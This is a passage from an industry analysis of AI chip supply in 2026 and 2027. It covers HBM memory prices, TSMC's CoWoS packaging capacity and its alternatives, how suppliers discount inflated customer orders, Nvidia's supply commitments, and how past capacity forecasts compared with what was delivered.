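| B200's HBM | $15 | 3 times | $5.00 |
| HBM4, before the increase | $16.70 | 4 times | $4.20 |
| HBM4, forecast for 2027 | $36 | 4 times | $9.00 |

When ordinary DRAM sells for more than the price in the last column, a maker earns more revenue by making it instead of HBM. In practice, makers switch at a lower DRAM price, because stacking and testing make HBM more expensive to produce.

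HBM had long been more profitable than ordinary DRAM, which gave makers a reason to produce more of it. By March 2026, ordinary DRAM prices had risen so much that its margins were close to or above those on existing HBM contracts. Chiam and colleagues predicted that buyers would have to pay more for extra HBM in the next round of negotiations. Hart reports a 121% increase in HBM contract prices for 2027, which fits that prediction well. The increase would raise the cost of the memory in one Rubin from $4,800 to about $10,400.

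A higher HBM price gives makers a reason to switch wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, but it doesn't create new wafers. AI servers also need a lot of ordinary memory. Each Vera processor in Nvidia's Rubin systems comes with 1,536 gigabytes of it, three times as much as its predecessor. A large enough switch to HBM could leave too few servers for the finished accelerators.

Weak sales of phones and PCs could release some memory. In one of Chiam and colleagues' scenarios, consumer shipments fall by 25%, which frees ordinary memory equal, in bits, to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. But HBM needs three to four times the wafer area per bit, so the same wafers would make only 20–27% more HBM. With a 10% fall, closer to what Chiam and colleagues expected, the gain would be 8–11%. They also believe that memory makers had already planned for a decline of 10–15%, so supply forecasts may already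 include that gain.

### What memory makers have promised for 2027 and 2028

In August 2026, *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) reported that memory makers had finished much of their negotiating over 2027 supply. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had allocated all their 2027 DRAM and HBM, according to *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄”，应验“明年是存储最短缺年份”* (鲍), and buyers typically received only 60–70% of what they wanted. The chairman of Adata, which buys memory chips to make its own products, expected HBM and AI servers to take about 70% of DRAM capacity.

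The gap appears even larger for HBM, based on SK Hynix's figures. In October, the company reported requests for more than twice what it could supply, and it had already committed over half of its planned 2027 and 2028 capacity under long-term contracts. It expects the shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

SK Hynix benefits when customers believe this, because fear of a shortage supports prices and leads customers to sign long contracts. But its operating margin in the third quarter was 80%, which would be almost impossible if they could buy elsewhere.

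Memory makers are building new plants, but most will open too late to add much to supply in 2027. Micron said in December 2025 that its first new Idaho plant would produce wafers from mid-2027 and that a second would operate by the end of 2028. Samsung said in November 2025 that it planned to start a new line at Pyeongtaek, South Korea, in 2028. SK Hynix has opened a cleanroom in Cheongju, intended mainly for HBM, and plans to open the first plant at its new Yongin site in 2027.

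New DRAM plants face the same delays between opening and full output as TSMC's plants, and their chips must then be stacked and packaged. A DRAM plant that starts in mid-2027 will have little effect on accelerator sales until 2028. For 2027, memory makers can increase HBM supply mainly by filling cleanrooms they already have, improving yields and making less ordinary DRAM.

Demand may grow faster than that. Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Group, which controls SK Hynix, expected demand for AI chips to rise 60–100% in 2027 and demand for all types of memory to rise 50–60%. Future designs will also use more memory per accelerator. Chiam and colleagues expect Rubin Ultra, a larger version of Rubin, to have about four times as much memory. If every customer moved from Rubin to a package like Rubin Ultra, a memory maker that doubled its HBM output could supply only half as many accelerators as before.

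### Is packaging easing?

In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS as "tight but easing" and called wafer production the main bottleneck. They argued that TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the number of N3 wafers it can make and has no reason to build packaging lines it can't supply with wafers.

TSMC has pointed to different limits at different times. The table draws on StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* for October 2025, its summary of the January 2026 call, TSMC's transcript for July and 郑's report for October 2026.

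| Date | What TSMC said |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Wafer and packaging capacity for AI are both tight |
| January 2026 | TSMC's wafer supply is the main bottleneck for AI |
| July 2026 | Packaging is "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" |
| October 2026 | The gap in wafer supply is still large, and Wei can't tell whether it will widen or narrow |

The July statement and the March analysis can both be right, because a shortage can ease and still limit output. TrendForce reported in June that CoWoS supply was about 20% short of demand, and its source expected the gap to narrow to about 10% by the end of the year. A 10% gap would be half as large, but some customers still couldn't package all their chips.

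Demand also changed between the two statements. When TSMC raised its capital budget in July, it cited the new market for AI agents in particular. TSMC also found ways to get more N3 wafers out of its plants, which added to the demand for packaging.

Wei was answering a question about Intel's competing technology. Liu (2026), in *TSMC welcomes EMIB relief as MediaTek pressure eases*, took his remark to mean that tight packaging capacity had already limited customers' growth to some extent. The remark was partly convenient, because an executive whose customers are trying a competitor would rather blame full order books than a better product. But Wei also said that packaging done elsewhere would help TSMC sell more wafers. That makes sense only if TSMC has, or expects to have, more wafers than its own packaging lines can handle. Packaging was therefore the limit for at least some customers in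 July.

The input that limits output could change within months, as a rough calculation shows. In 2025 the four designers used about 0.68 logic wafers for every CoWoS wafer. At that ratio, the average 2026 CoWoS capacity of 100,000 wafers a month would need about 68,000 logic wafers a month. Applying Chiam and colleagues' AI share of just under 60% to TechNode's figure for N3 capacity gives about 100,000 N3 wafers a month for AI. Excluding processors and network chips would lower that total, while adding the N5 wafers for Blackwell would raise it. Either adjustment is large enough to determine whether logic or packaging runs out first.

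### Alternatives to CoWoS

Outside packaging firms are the most immediate alternative. TrendForce reports that TSMC has sent them some of its simpler products and that equipment suppliers expected ASE to more than triple its CoWoS capacity, to 20,000–25,000 wafers a month.

Such figures are easy to misread because a packager may handle only the last stage of CoWoS, attaching units to substrates. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) attributes ASE's growth mainly to that stage and to testing wafers. ASE's work frees staff and floor space at TSMC, but the interposer still has to go through TSMC's lines. Adding ASE's substrate capacity to TSMC's interposer capacity therefore counts the same accelerators twice.

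The firms have also begun to bond chips to interposers, and they have their own versions of the whole process. ASE's version, FOCoS, connects the chips through layers of wiring, now up to twelve, instead of solid silicon. SPIL's version, FOEB, adds small silicon bridges, much as CoWoS-L does. Nvidia has used Amkor to package H200s meant for China, so an older design can move to another packager when a customer needs it.

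Intel's EMIB (Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge) connects neighbouring chips through small silicon bridges set into the substrate under their edges, instead of through an interposer. Wiring is therefore dense only where chips meet. The newer EMIB-T also runs connections vertically through the bridges, which helps deliver power to the chips above. Amazon is adopting EMIB for Trainium and Google for TPUs, to different degrees.

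Most of the relief will come later. TrendForce reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in mid-2026 that EMIB-T was heading for high-volume production to support customers' ramp-ups in 2027. Some packaging work may already have moved to Intel. In August, TrendForce's *Intel EMIB-T Push Gains Momentum as TSMC CoWoS Crunch Drives Spillover* (2026) relayed a report that customers Intel shares with TSMC were sending packaging orders to Intel's plant in Malaysia. This would let TSMC ship more logic wafers, as Wei had hoped.

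EMIB uses no interposer wafers, so accelerators packaged with it don't appear in any CoWoS total. If Google moved a third of its TPUs to EMIB, someone forecasting supply from CoWoS wafers would miss that third and might mistake the change for falling demand.

Panel-based packaging is further away. TSMC is developing a version called CoPoS (Chip-on-Panel-on-Substrate), which Wei presented in October as a way to control future costs, not as a fix for the current shortage.

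### Substrates and glass cloth

All of these packaging methods except a few experimental ones use a substrate, and larger packages need larger substrates. EMIB also makes the substrate more complicated. Moving from CoWoS to EMIB can therefore shift a shortage from TSMC to substrate makers such as Unimicron, which TrendForce expects to benefit from Intel's progress.

The two materials that matter most in a substrate are ABF (Ajinomoto Build-up Film), which insulates the layers of wiring, and glass cloth, which stiffens the core. Large packages need a special glass cloth that barely expands when heated, because a substrate that warps can break the connections to the chips. Nittobo, a Japanese company, makes most of this low-expansion cloth, and buyers have complained of shortages since 2025.

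It is unclear how many fewer accelerators were made because of these shortages. An analyst on TSMC's October call named ABF, along with HBM and packaging, as a possible limit on AI supply but gave no estimate of its effect. Epoch AI's shares can't be used to estimate it because they cover only logic, HBM and CoWoS. Substrates and circuit boards cost far less than HBM, so designers have good reason to pay more for them or hold larger stocks. A shortage is therefore more likely to delay particular products for months than to limit the whole industry for years.

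### The position in late 2026

Judging by prices, memory appears to be the scarcest input. HBM4 prices are forecast to rise 121%, compared with reported increases of up to 15% for N3 wafers and 20% for CoWoS. But TSMC deliberately keeps its prices below what customers would pay. Wei said in July that he would like to charge four or five times as much, but that customers couldn't survive such an increase. TSMC's small increases partly reflect this policy, so they don't show that its wafers are easy to get.

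Memory also appears to be in shorter supply than CoWoS. CoWoS was 10–20% short in June estimates, while memory buyers got 30–40% less than they wanted for 2027. Buyers often ask for more than they need during a shortage, so the true memory gap is probably smaller.

A comparison in gigabytes avoids both problems. At $15 per gigabyte, the four designers' $31.5 billion of HBM in 2025 comes to about 3,750 gigabytes for each CoWoS wafer they used. At that ratio, TSMC's estimated CoWoS output in 2026 would need 4.5 billion gigabytes of HBM, close to the demand of 4.4 billion implied by Chiam and colleagues' figures.

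If TSMC's capacity then rises evenly from 130,000 wafers a month to 200,000 by the end of 2027, filling its lines would take about 7.4 billion gigabytes of HBM, nearly 70% more than in 2026. Because HBM4 needs more area per bit, memory makers might have to double the wafers they devote to HBM in a year when few of their new plants will be at full output. Outside packaging firms and Intel would need memory on top of that.

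Memory is therefore the most likely limit on the total number of accelerators in 2027, though not by a wide margin. Server processors will use some of the CoWoS wafers but no HBM, which lowers the amount of HBM needed. Packaging could become the limit again if TSMC's new machines start late or memory makers switch more ordinary DRAM production to HBM than planned.

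## Customer orders and how suppliers discount them

Chip designers tell their suppliers months or years ahead how many wafers and how much memory they expect to need, and suppliers use these forecasts to decide what to build. The forecasts become less reliable in a shortage, when every buyer has a reason to exaggerate. Building everything customers ask for can leave a supplier with plants nobody needs, so suppliers have to judge how much of the demand is real.

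### Why buyers ask for more than they need

*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) explains why orders become a worse guide to demand as they pass from retailers back to manufacturers. One cause it analyses is rationing. A supplier that can't fill every order often gives each buyer the same fraction of its order, so a buyer that expects to receive half can order twice what it needs.

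Suppose a supplier has 100 units, and buyers A and B each need 60.

| Situation | A orders | B orders | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both order what they need | 60 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| A exaggerates | 90 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| B responds | 90 | 135 | 40 | 60 |
| A matches B | 135 | 135 | 50 | 50 |

Neither buyer ends up better off, but their orders now total 270 units. The real shortage is 20 units, but the supplier's order book suggests a shortage of 170. If the supplier built enough capacity to fill the orders, the buyers would cancel more than half of them.

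If exaggeration cost nothing, orders could rise without limit. Lee and colleagues' model limits them by making the supplier's output uncertain, so that a buyer who asks for too much may receive all of it. In a simplified version, the supplier has only 100 units with probability p and otherwise fills every order. A buyer loses m on each unit it lacks and h on each surplus unit. When both buyers order q, ordering one more unit brings a buyer 25 ÷ q extra units in a shortage. They stop raising their orders when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

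p × m × 25 ÷ q = (1 − p) × h

q = 25 × (m ÷ h) × p ÷ (1 − p)

If the result is below 60, each buyer simply orders the 60 it needs.

Nvidia's margins give a rough value for m ÷ h. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* reports a gross margin of 75% for the quarter that ended in July 2026. Missing a $100 sale therefore costs Nvidia about $75 of profit, while unused parts for that sale cost it at most about $25, a ratio of three to one. If the chance of a shortage is 50%, two buyers with this ratio order 75 units each, 25% more than they need. If the chance is 80%, they order 300 each. These numbers are only illustrative, but reports of scarcity can multiply orders in this way even when buyers' needs stay the same.

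Measures of a shortage that rely on requests are unreliable because buyers can inflate their orders. Memory buyers typically received 60–70% of what they requested for 2027. A buyer that needs 100 units and expects to receive 65% of its order can request 154 and still get all 100. High memory prices show that the shortage is real, but the share of orders filled doesn't show how large it is.

Chip designers can exaggerate their orders more easily for memory than for logic. A designer can order the same gigabytes from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron and later drop the orders it doesn't need. It can't easily do this with TSMC's N3 wafers, because a chip designed for TSMC's process must be redesigned before another foundry can make it. C.C. Wei said on TSMC's July 2026 call that adopting a foundry's technology and ramping it up takes about five years.

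The same demand can still reach TSMC twice through different designers. If a cloud company hasn't decided whether to fill a data centre with Nvidia or AMD accelerators, both designers may count on the order. Safety margins also compound. If an AI developer, its cloud provider and the chip designer each ask for 10% more than they expect to use, the demand that reaches TSMC is 33% too high.

### How TSMC checks its customers' forecasts

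A JPMorgan analyst asked Wei in July how TSMC decides how much capacity to add. Wei said he believed that every customer told him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". He blamed ambition, which he considered part of a chief executive's job. Combined forecasts can exceed the whole market even when no customer is trying to secure a larger share of capacity. If three designers each expect to win 40% of the market, TSMC receives forecasts for 120% of it.

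TSMC corrects for this by assessing demand both bottom-up and top-down. The bottom-up assessment adds up what customers plan to make, product by product. The top-down one starts from the size of the whole market, so it doesn't rise when individual customers are too optimistic. TSMC doesn't publish either calculation, but a top-down assessment could be based on electricity supply. Nvidia expects each generation of its hardware at a planned site in Ohio to include about 1.5 million GPUs. That is about 350,000 per gigawatt if the estimate refers to the site's first 4.25 gigawatts. At that rate, if data centres had 15 gigawatts of new power for GPUs in a year, they could run about 5.3 million. If designers' forecasts for that year added up to 7 million, about 1.7 million GPUs would have no power.

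TSMC also talks to its customers' customers, mainly the large cloud providers. They know which sites they are building, so they can reveal when two chip designers are counting on the same data centre. But they also have a reason to overstate demand, because they benefit from plentiful chips and don't pay for idle TSMC plants.

Customers have more difficulty misleading a supplier that makes physical checks. Wei said in July that TSMC was looking at the buildings, locations and racks of AI data centres to make sure its chips would not end up in inventory. By October, according to 张's transcript, TSMC had sent its own teams to check construction and power supply at data centres in the United States. Wei said the results were good and the cloud providers were well prepared.

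The inspections show whether a customer can install its chips, so they are most useful for allocating wafers over the next year or two. They are much less useful for deciding whether to build a factory, because a new plant takes years to reach full output and few data centres for that period exist yet to inspect. A finished building with power also doesn't show that AI services will earn enough to pay for the chips inside. Wei expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but couldn't rule out a dip before then, and he admitted that TSMC's judgement might be wrong.

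In October, TSMC said it was expanding to meet its own assessment of demand. If that assessment is lower than what customers request in total, TSMC will leave some requests unfilled even if every plant opens on time. TSMC may therefore not intend to close the whole gap its customers complain about.

### What makes an order credible

An order is stronger evidence of demand when the buyer loses money by not taking the goods. In the two-buyer example, this corresponds to a higher h. If the chance of a shortage is 50%, both buyers order honestly when a surplus unit costs them as much as a missing one.

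A non-cancellable purchase has this effect because the buyer has to pay even if it no longer wants the goods. But the buyer may be unable to pay, or the supplier may agree to soften the contract to keep an important customer. Prepayment protects the supplier better because the supplier already has the money and can use it to buy equipment.

A supplier can test whether a buyer expects demand to outlast the shortage by asking for a multi-year contract. A buyer that inflates its order only to get a larger ration has little reason to promise purchases for years when supply may be plentiful. A long contract is weak evidence of that expectation, however, if the buyer can reset the volume every year.

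Suppliers can also remove the reward for exaggerating orders. Lee and colleagues recommended rationing supply by past sales instead of current orders. This works well when market shares are stable, but it would favour established accelerator designers over new ones, whose past sales are small.

A long-term agreement can lead directly to new capacity. In November 2026, Nvidia announced one with Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, which plans to expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. Production is due to begin in the second half of 2027, and the additional capacity is targeted for the third quarter of 2028. The announcement gives no purchase volume or penalty for buying less, so outsiders can't tell how much of Kinsus's risk Nvidia has taken on.

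### Nvidia's supply commitments in 2026

Nvidia's purchase commitments are the largest public sign of how much supply a designer expects to need. They were $95.2 billion in January 2026, according to Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*. The October figure below is from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's November filing. The last column shows the commitments divided by Nvidia's cost of goods sold that quarter.

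| Quarter ended | Supply commitments | Cost of goods sold | Quarters covered at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | $119 billion | $20.5 billion | 5.8 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $24.1 billion | 11.6 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $29.2 billion | 13.4 |

Nvidia's cost of goods sold rose 43% between April and October, while its commitments more than tripled. Most of the increase in commitments therefore came from Nvidia contracting further ahead or for faster growth, not from the growth it had already achieved.

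Nvidia attributed the jump in July mainly to memory. 정 (2026), in *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원*, linked it to long-term supply contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Nvidia (2026) gives the fullest description in its quarterly filing, which lists the commitments as "primarily memory and manufacturing facilities" for its data-centre systems. They cover current and future products.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* put the quarter's new memory commitments at up to $160 billion. That is exactly how much Nvidia's total commitments rose, from $119 billion to $279 billion, so the article treats the whole increase as memory. The increase is also net of commitments fulfilled by deliveries, so Nvidia probably signed new contracts worth more than $160 billion during the quarter, some of them for things other than memory.

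Headlines sometimes combine supply commitments with other kinds. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, gave both the $390 billion for supply and a $540 billion total that includes commitments to customers. In July, supply made up $279 billion of $366 billion in commitments, and the rest included cloud services, data-centre leases and investments in other companies. Only the supply figure bears on how many accelerators Nvidia can build.

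The filing also gives the years in which the July commitments fall.

| Period | Supply commitments |
|---|---|
| August 2026 to January 2027 | $92 billion |
| Year to January 2028 | $87 billion |
| Year to January 2029 | $88 billion |
| Later | $12 billion |

The $87 billion for the year to January 2028 is less than Nvidia's cost of goods sold at the July quarter's rate, which was already $96 billion a year, and the company was planning to grow. Nvidia therefore still had to secure a large part of its supply for that year, and the additional $111 billion it reported in November may be partly for this.

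How much memory a dollar commitment buys also depends on the price. $160 billion buys 10.7 billion gigabytes of HBM at $15 per gigabyte, the price Epoch AI assumes for the B200's memory, but only 4.4 billion at the $36 forecast for HBM4 in 2027. Rising memory prices may therefore account for part of the rise in commitments.

Some of the commitments are also closer to forecasts than to purchases, because Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or adjust them before it places a firm order, though changes may cost it money. Nvidia doesn't disclose how much of the total is flexible in this way.

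Even the firm part of Nvidia's commitments probably exceeds its central forecast of demand. A company that loses three times as much on a missed sale as on surplus parts should buy enough to cover demand in three out of four cases, rather than the half that a central forecast would cover. Buying early also keeps scarce memory away from competitors. The commitments therefore aren't an unbiased estimate of what customers will buy, but they are much better evidence than a statement such as Nvidia founder Jensen Huang's in August that demand was growing much faster than the 70% that supply allowed (Fortune, 2026).

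### Who loses if demand falls

Nvidia would take the first losses. In April 2025, the US government began requiring a licence for exports of the H20, an accelerator Nvidia made for China. Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for excess H20 stock and purchase obligations. In the six months that included the rule change, its charges for goods it had agreed to buy but no longer needed were $3.1 billion, so a large part of the loss came from goods that suppliers hadn't yet delivered.

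The sums are now far larger. Writing off 10% of the $390 billion would cost Nvidia $39 billion, or 60% of the $65.3 billion net income it reported for the October quarter. Nvidia could easily survive that, and it would probably lose less, because it can use memory meant for one product in another, which it couldn't do with finished H20s. An industry-wide fall in demand would be worse, because memory prices would also drop and Nvidia might have to keep paying the prices it agreed to during the shortage.

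Nvidia also carries some of its customers' risk. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease and power payments at the Ohio site, in phases as the buildings are completed. It has also committed to buying $36 billion of cloud services from companies that buy its hardware, an amount that falls when they find other users. If demand for AI computing fell, Nvidia could face claims under these agreements while paying for memory it didn't need. Wei said in July that TSMC doesn't finance its customers' customers. For TSMC, an order that depends on Nvidia's guarantee is weaker evidence of demand than one a cloud company pays for itself.

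Nvidia gets little of the same protection from its customers. They may have signed binding orders, but at the end of July Nvidia held only $2.8 billion of customer advances, equal to about 1% of its supply commitments. Customers were also taking an average of 60 days to pay, up from 45 a quarter earlier, because Nvidia had given some large customers more time.

Suppliers carry most of the risk in later years. About 96% of the July commitments fall before the end of January 2029, but a TSMC plant started in December 2026 would not reach full output until late 2029 at the earliest. A supplier that builds a plant to meet Nvidia's orders will still be running it long after those contracts expire and will have to find buyers at whatever prices apply then.

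### Announcing capacity to influence others

TSMC's customers and competitors respond to its plans as well as its output, which gives it reasons to announce capacity early. One reason is to discourage rivals. Samsung and Intel can justify a new leading-edge plant only if they expect to fill it, and they will expect fewer orders if they believe TSMC will expand enough to take those orders itself. Wei said in July that TSMC always considers competitors when it plans capacity, and in October that it had no intention of leaving business to others.

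Another reason is to reassure customers. A designer that expects TSMC to catch up with demand has less reason to spend years moving a product to another foundry or to over-order. In the two-buyer example, an announcement that lowered the expected chance of a shortage from 80% to 50% would cut each order from 300 units to 75 before the supplier had added any capacity.

The additional $100 billion that TSMC pledged to Arizona in July would serve both purposes, and it also pleased the American officials whose support Wei acknowledged. The pledge has no firm schedule, so TSMC committed little by making it and can slow the work if demand weakens. It becomes more credible as TSMC spends money it can't recover, first on buildings and then on tools.

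However, TSMC has good reason not to announce plants it doesn't intend to build. Its customers plan products around its capacity years ahead and would notice if it repeatedly failed to build them. A pledge with no schedule is best read as the amount TSMC would like to build if demand stays strong.

### Evidence from pulp and paper

The best-known test of how rivals respond to capacity announcements is Christensen and Caves (1997), *Cheap Talk and Investment Rivalry in the Pulp and Paper Industry*, which compared the announced expansion projects that North American companies completed with those they abandoned. Economists use "cheap talk" to mean statements that involve no expense or commitment. If a company announces a mill and then learns that its rivals are planning mills too, its decision to go ahead or not shows how seriously it takes their plans.

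Christensen and Caves found that in markets where many companies competed, unexpected announcements by rivals made a company more likely to abandon its own project. The announcements did not have this effect in more concentrated markets.

The study applies only partly to TSMC. Chip factories, like paper mills, are expensive, take years to build and add capacity in large steps. But a paper buyer can switch mills far more easily than Nvidia can switch foundries. Even the concentrated paper markets had several substantial producers, whereas TSMC has about 90% of advanced logic capacity. Whether TSMC completes a plant probably depends much more on its customers than on its rivals' announcements. Intel's delays in Ohio and Samsung's in Texas also had more to do with a lack of customers than with TSMC's plans.

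The findings apply better to memory, where three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make products that buyers can partly substitute for one another. All three plan new plants for 2027 or 2028. Long-term contracts give them some protection that papermakers may have lacked, but over-ordering is easier in memory. If the three behave like companies in concentrated paper markets, none will cancel a plant in response to the others' construction, and all three could add capacity for the same inflated orders.

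## How past capacity forecasts compare with what was delivered

Most forecasts of TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026 were too low, three of them by about 30%, judging by estimates from the second half of that year. Forecasts for the end of 2024 and 2025 were closer, with some too high and others too low. TSMC has never confirmed how much capacity it delivered, so the size of every error depends on an estimate.

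### Forecasts since 2024

One of the earliest forecasts, in TweakTown's *TSMC to expand advanced packaging capacity at 3 plants* (2024), cited unnamed industry estimates. In August 2024, after TSMC had bought a display-panel factory to use for packaging, Chen and Shen's *TSMC to see CoWoS production capacity reach 60,000 wafers in 2025* reported what industry sources expected for the next two years.

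In October 2024, the Taiwanese financial news site Money DJ reported much higher figures. *TSMC CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient*, by btarunr, cites Money DJ's supply-chain sources as saying that TSMC had already told equipment makers which machines it needed for 2026 and placed orders. TechSpot published the same numbers, so the two articles count as one forecast. In December, TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) reported a lower forecast, which the newspaper *Commercial Times* had obtained from institutional investors.

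The research arm of DIGITIMES made its forecast in June 2025. A Morgan Stanley forecast appears in an undated summary on Webull, a share-trading platform, and probably also dates from 2025.

The table gives each forecast in wafers per month, with its error in parentheses. The errors compare midpoints with the estimates in the last row. Those estimates come from Epoch AI for 2024 and 2025, and from the equipment makers quoted by 东方财富网 for 2026.

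| Date | Source | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Industry estimates, via TweakTown | 45,000–50,000 (+27%) | 50,000 (−29%) | – |
| August 2024 | Industry sources, via Chen and Shen | – | 60,000 (−14%) | 70,000–80,000 (−42%) |
| Before October 2024 | Earlier view, via btarunr | – | – | 100,000–120,000 (−15%) |
| October 2024 | Money DJ, via btarunr | 35,000–40,000 (0%) | 80,000 (+14%) | 140,000–150,000 (+12%) |
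| December 2024 | *Commercial Times*, via TrendForce | 35,000 (−7%) | 70,000 (0%) | 90,000 (−31%) |
| June 2025 | DIGITIMES | – | – | 88,000 (−32%) |
| Probably 2025 | Morgan Stanley, via Webull | – | – | 90,000–95,000 (−29%) |
| April 2026 | TechNews, via TrendForce | – | – | 115,000–140,000 (−2%) |
| June 2026 | *Economic Daily News*, via TrendForce | – | – | 120,000–140,000 (0%) |
| – | Later estimate | 35,000–40,000 | 65,000–75,000 | More than 130,000 |

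The 2026 estimate is provisional because it dates from July. But packaging tools have such long lead times that equipment makers already knew in July about almost every machine that could be running by December.

Some sources give a figure for "2026" without specifying the end of the year. If Chen and Shen's sources meant the 2026 average, which was about 100,000 wafers a month, their error shrinks from −42% to −25%.

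### Did forecasts improve with time?

Forecasts for 2026 did not steadily improve as the year approached. Money DJ's forecast, made 26 months ahead, was 12% too high, while DIGITIMES's, made 18 months ahead, was 32% too low. Estimates converged on about 130,000 only in spring 2026, when most of the machines must already have been on order.

Even then, some widely used figures were out of date. Epoch AI's methodology, written in spring 2026 or later, still gives 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of the year. Using the midpoint of that range would have underestimated the number of wafers processed in 2026 by 15%.

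Three of the forecasts lie between 88,000 and 95,000, but they may not be independent, because analysts who talk to the same suppliers tend to make the same mistakes. Morgan Stanley described its figure as close to its earlier one of 90,000, which is also the number investors gave the *Commercial Times*. Morgan Stanley and DIGITIMES also agreed that CoWoS-L would make up about three-quarters of TSMC's capacity.

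At least one of these forecasts should have looked doubtful when it was published. The December 2024 article put growth in CoWoS capacity at 50% a year from 2022 to 2026. To reach 90,000 wafers a month at that rate, TSMC would have needed nearly 18,000 in 2022, but Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2023 is 13,000 to 16,000. The growth rate and the forecast could not both be right, and both now seem to have been too low.

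TSMC also underestimated 2026. According to the equipment makers, it originally planned capacity for 110,000 wafers a month at the end of the year, so it exceeded its plan by about 18%. That plan may be old, since 110,000 is also the midpoint of the range Money DJ's sources expected before October 2024. If so, the brokers who forecast 90,000 expected less than TSMC was already planning to build.

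TSMC's sales forecasts were also too low. On its January 2026 earnings call, the company predicted that revenue would grow by close to 30% that year. It raised the forecast to slightly above 40% in July and to 44% in October. The low capacity forecasts therefore reflect a surge in demand that nearly everyone underestimated, so they are weak evidence that forecasters are always too cautious. If demand falls, the next forecasts could be too high.

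Errors in forecasts of year-end capacity also overstate errors in forecasts of supply. A forecaster who expected 90,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, and knew that TSMC had started the year at 70,000, would have predicted an average of 80,000. The actual average was about 100,000, so the forecast of the year's output would have been 20% too low, while the forecast of the December rate would have been 31% too low.

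### The rumours of early 2025

In January 2025, reports spread that Nvidia was cutting its CoWoS orders. C.C. Wei denied the reports on TSMC's earnings call that month, and Jensen Huang said Nvidia was moving from CoWoS-S to CoWoS-L, not buying less.

The totals support them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used twice as many CoWoS wafers in 2025 as in 2024. Cuts to CoWoS-S orders may well have been real, since unused stock built up around that version in mid-2025. But a supplier who sees orders for one version fall can't tell whether the customer is leaving or switching to another version.

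The rumours don't explain why TSMC ended 2025 with capacity for 70,000 wafers a month instead of the 80,000 that Money DJ had forecast. Investors had already given the lower figure to the *Commercial Times* in December 2024, a month before the rumours. Either TSMC had changed its plan by then or Money DJ's sources had been too optimistic from the start.

### Why DIGITIMES expected no shortage in 2026

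Doubts about Nvidia lasted longer in forecasts for 2026. In June 2025, DIGITIMES considered a shortage of CoWoS and similar packaging relatively unlikely in 2026. It expected growth in Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments to slow and American export restrictions to sharply reduce accelerator shipments to China. Meanwhile, TSMC, Amkor and the Chinese packager SJ Semiconductor were adding capacity.

DIGITIMES did expect some growth from cloud companies' custom accelerators, such as Google's TPUs, whose shipments it forecast would rise by more than 40%, and from Nvidia's Rubin, which it said would use more packaging wafers per chip.

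The forecast was that world packaging capacity would grow by 48% and shipments of high-end accelerators by nearly 30%, so capacity per accelerator could rise by about 14%. If the average package grew by less than that, there would be enough capacity for all the accelerators.

The assumption about China was mostly right, but demand elsewhere far exceeded the lost sales. The assumption about Nvidia was badly wrong. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026 was 103% higher than a year earlier.

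The first public sign that the forecast might be too low came within four months. In October 2025, Wei said AI demand was stronger than TSMC had thought three months before, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. At the time, TSMC expected its AI accelerator revenue to grow slightly faster than the mid-40s percent a year it had forecast earlier. In January 2026 it raised the forecast to mid-to-high 50s percent a year for 2024 to 2029. Asked for an update in July, Wei gave no number but called the growth "stronger and stronger and stronger".

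DIGITIMES also underestimated supply. It expected TSMC to have packaging capacity for 88,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, but TSMC was on course for 130,000, nearly 50% more. Packaging was still in short supply, and the most optimistic forecast in June 2026 was that the shortfall would narrow to 10% of demand by December. If 130,000 wafers a month met 90% of demand, total demand would be about 144,000, or 64% more than the capacity DIGITIMES had expected to be sufficient.

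The two errors are connected because TSMC expands in response to orders, so a forecaster who expects weak orders will also expect TSMC to build slowly. The 88,000 figure was therefore mainly a forecast of demand, and it is weak evidence of how fast TSMC could have built.

Some of the unexpected demand was for server processors rather than accelerators. According to TechNews, Mizuho raised its forecast for TSMC in July 2026 because AI was increasing demand for these processors.

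### Checking the estimates against firmer evidence

The main weakness of any such comparison is that forecasts and reported outcomes often come from the same sources. Epoch AI takes its figure for the end of 2025 from SemiWiki and TrendForce, and a year earlier TrendForce had relayed the forecast of 70,000. If the same investors and suppliers provided both numbers, the two may match only because those sources kept the same estimate.

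TSMC's packaging revenue is a more independent test. In January 2026, the company said that advanced packaging brought in about 8% of its revenue in 2024 and slightly over 10% in 2025. Total revenue was about $90 billion in 2024 and $122 billion in 2025, so packaging revenue rose from roughly $7.2 billion to roughly $12.2 billion.

Epoch AI's year-end estimates imply that CoWoS capacity rose from about 312,000 wafers in 2024 to 645,000 in 2025. If CoWoS accounted for the whole increase in packaging revenue, each additional wafer brought in about $15,000, which is within Epoch AI's assumed price range of $12,000 to $17,000.

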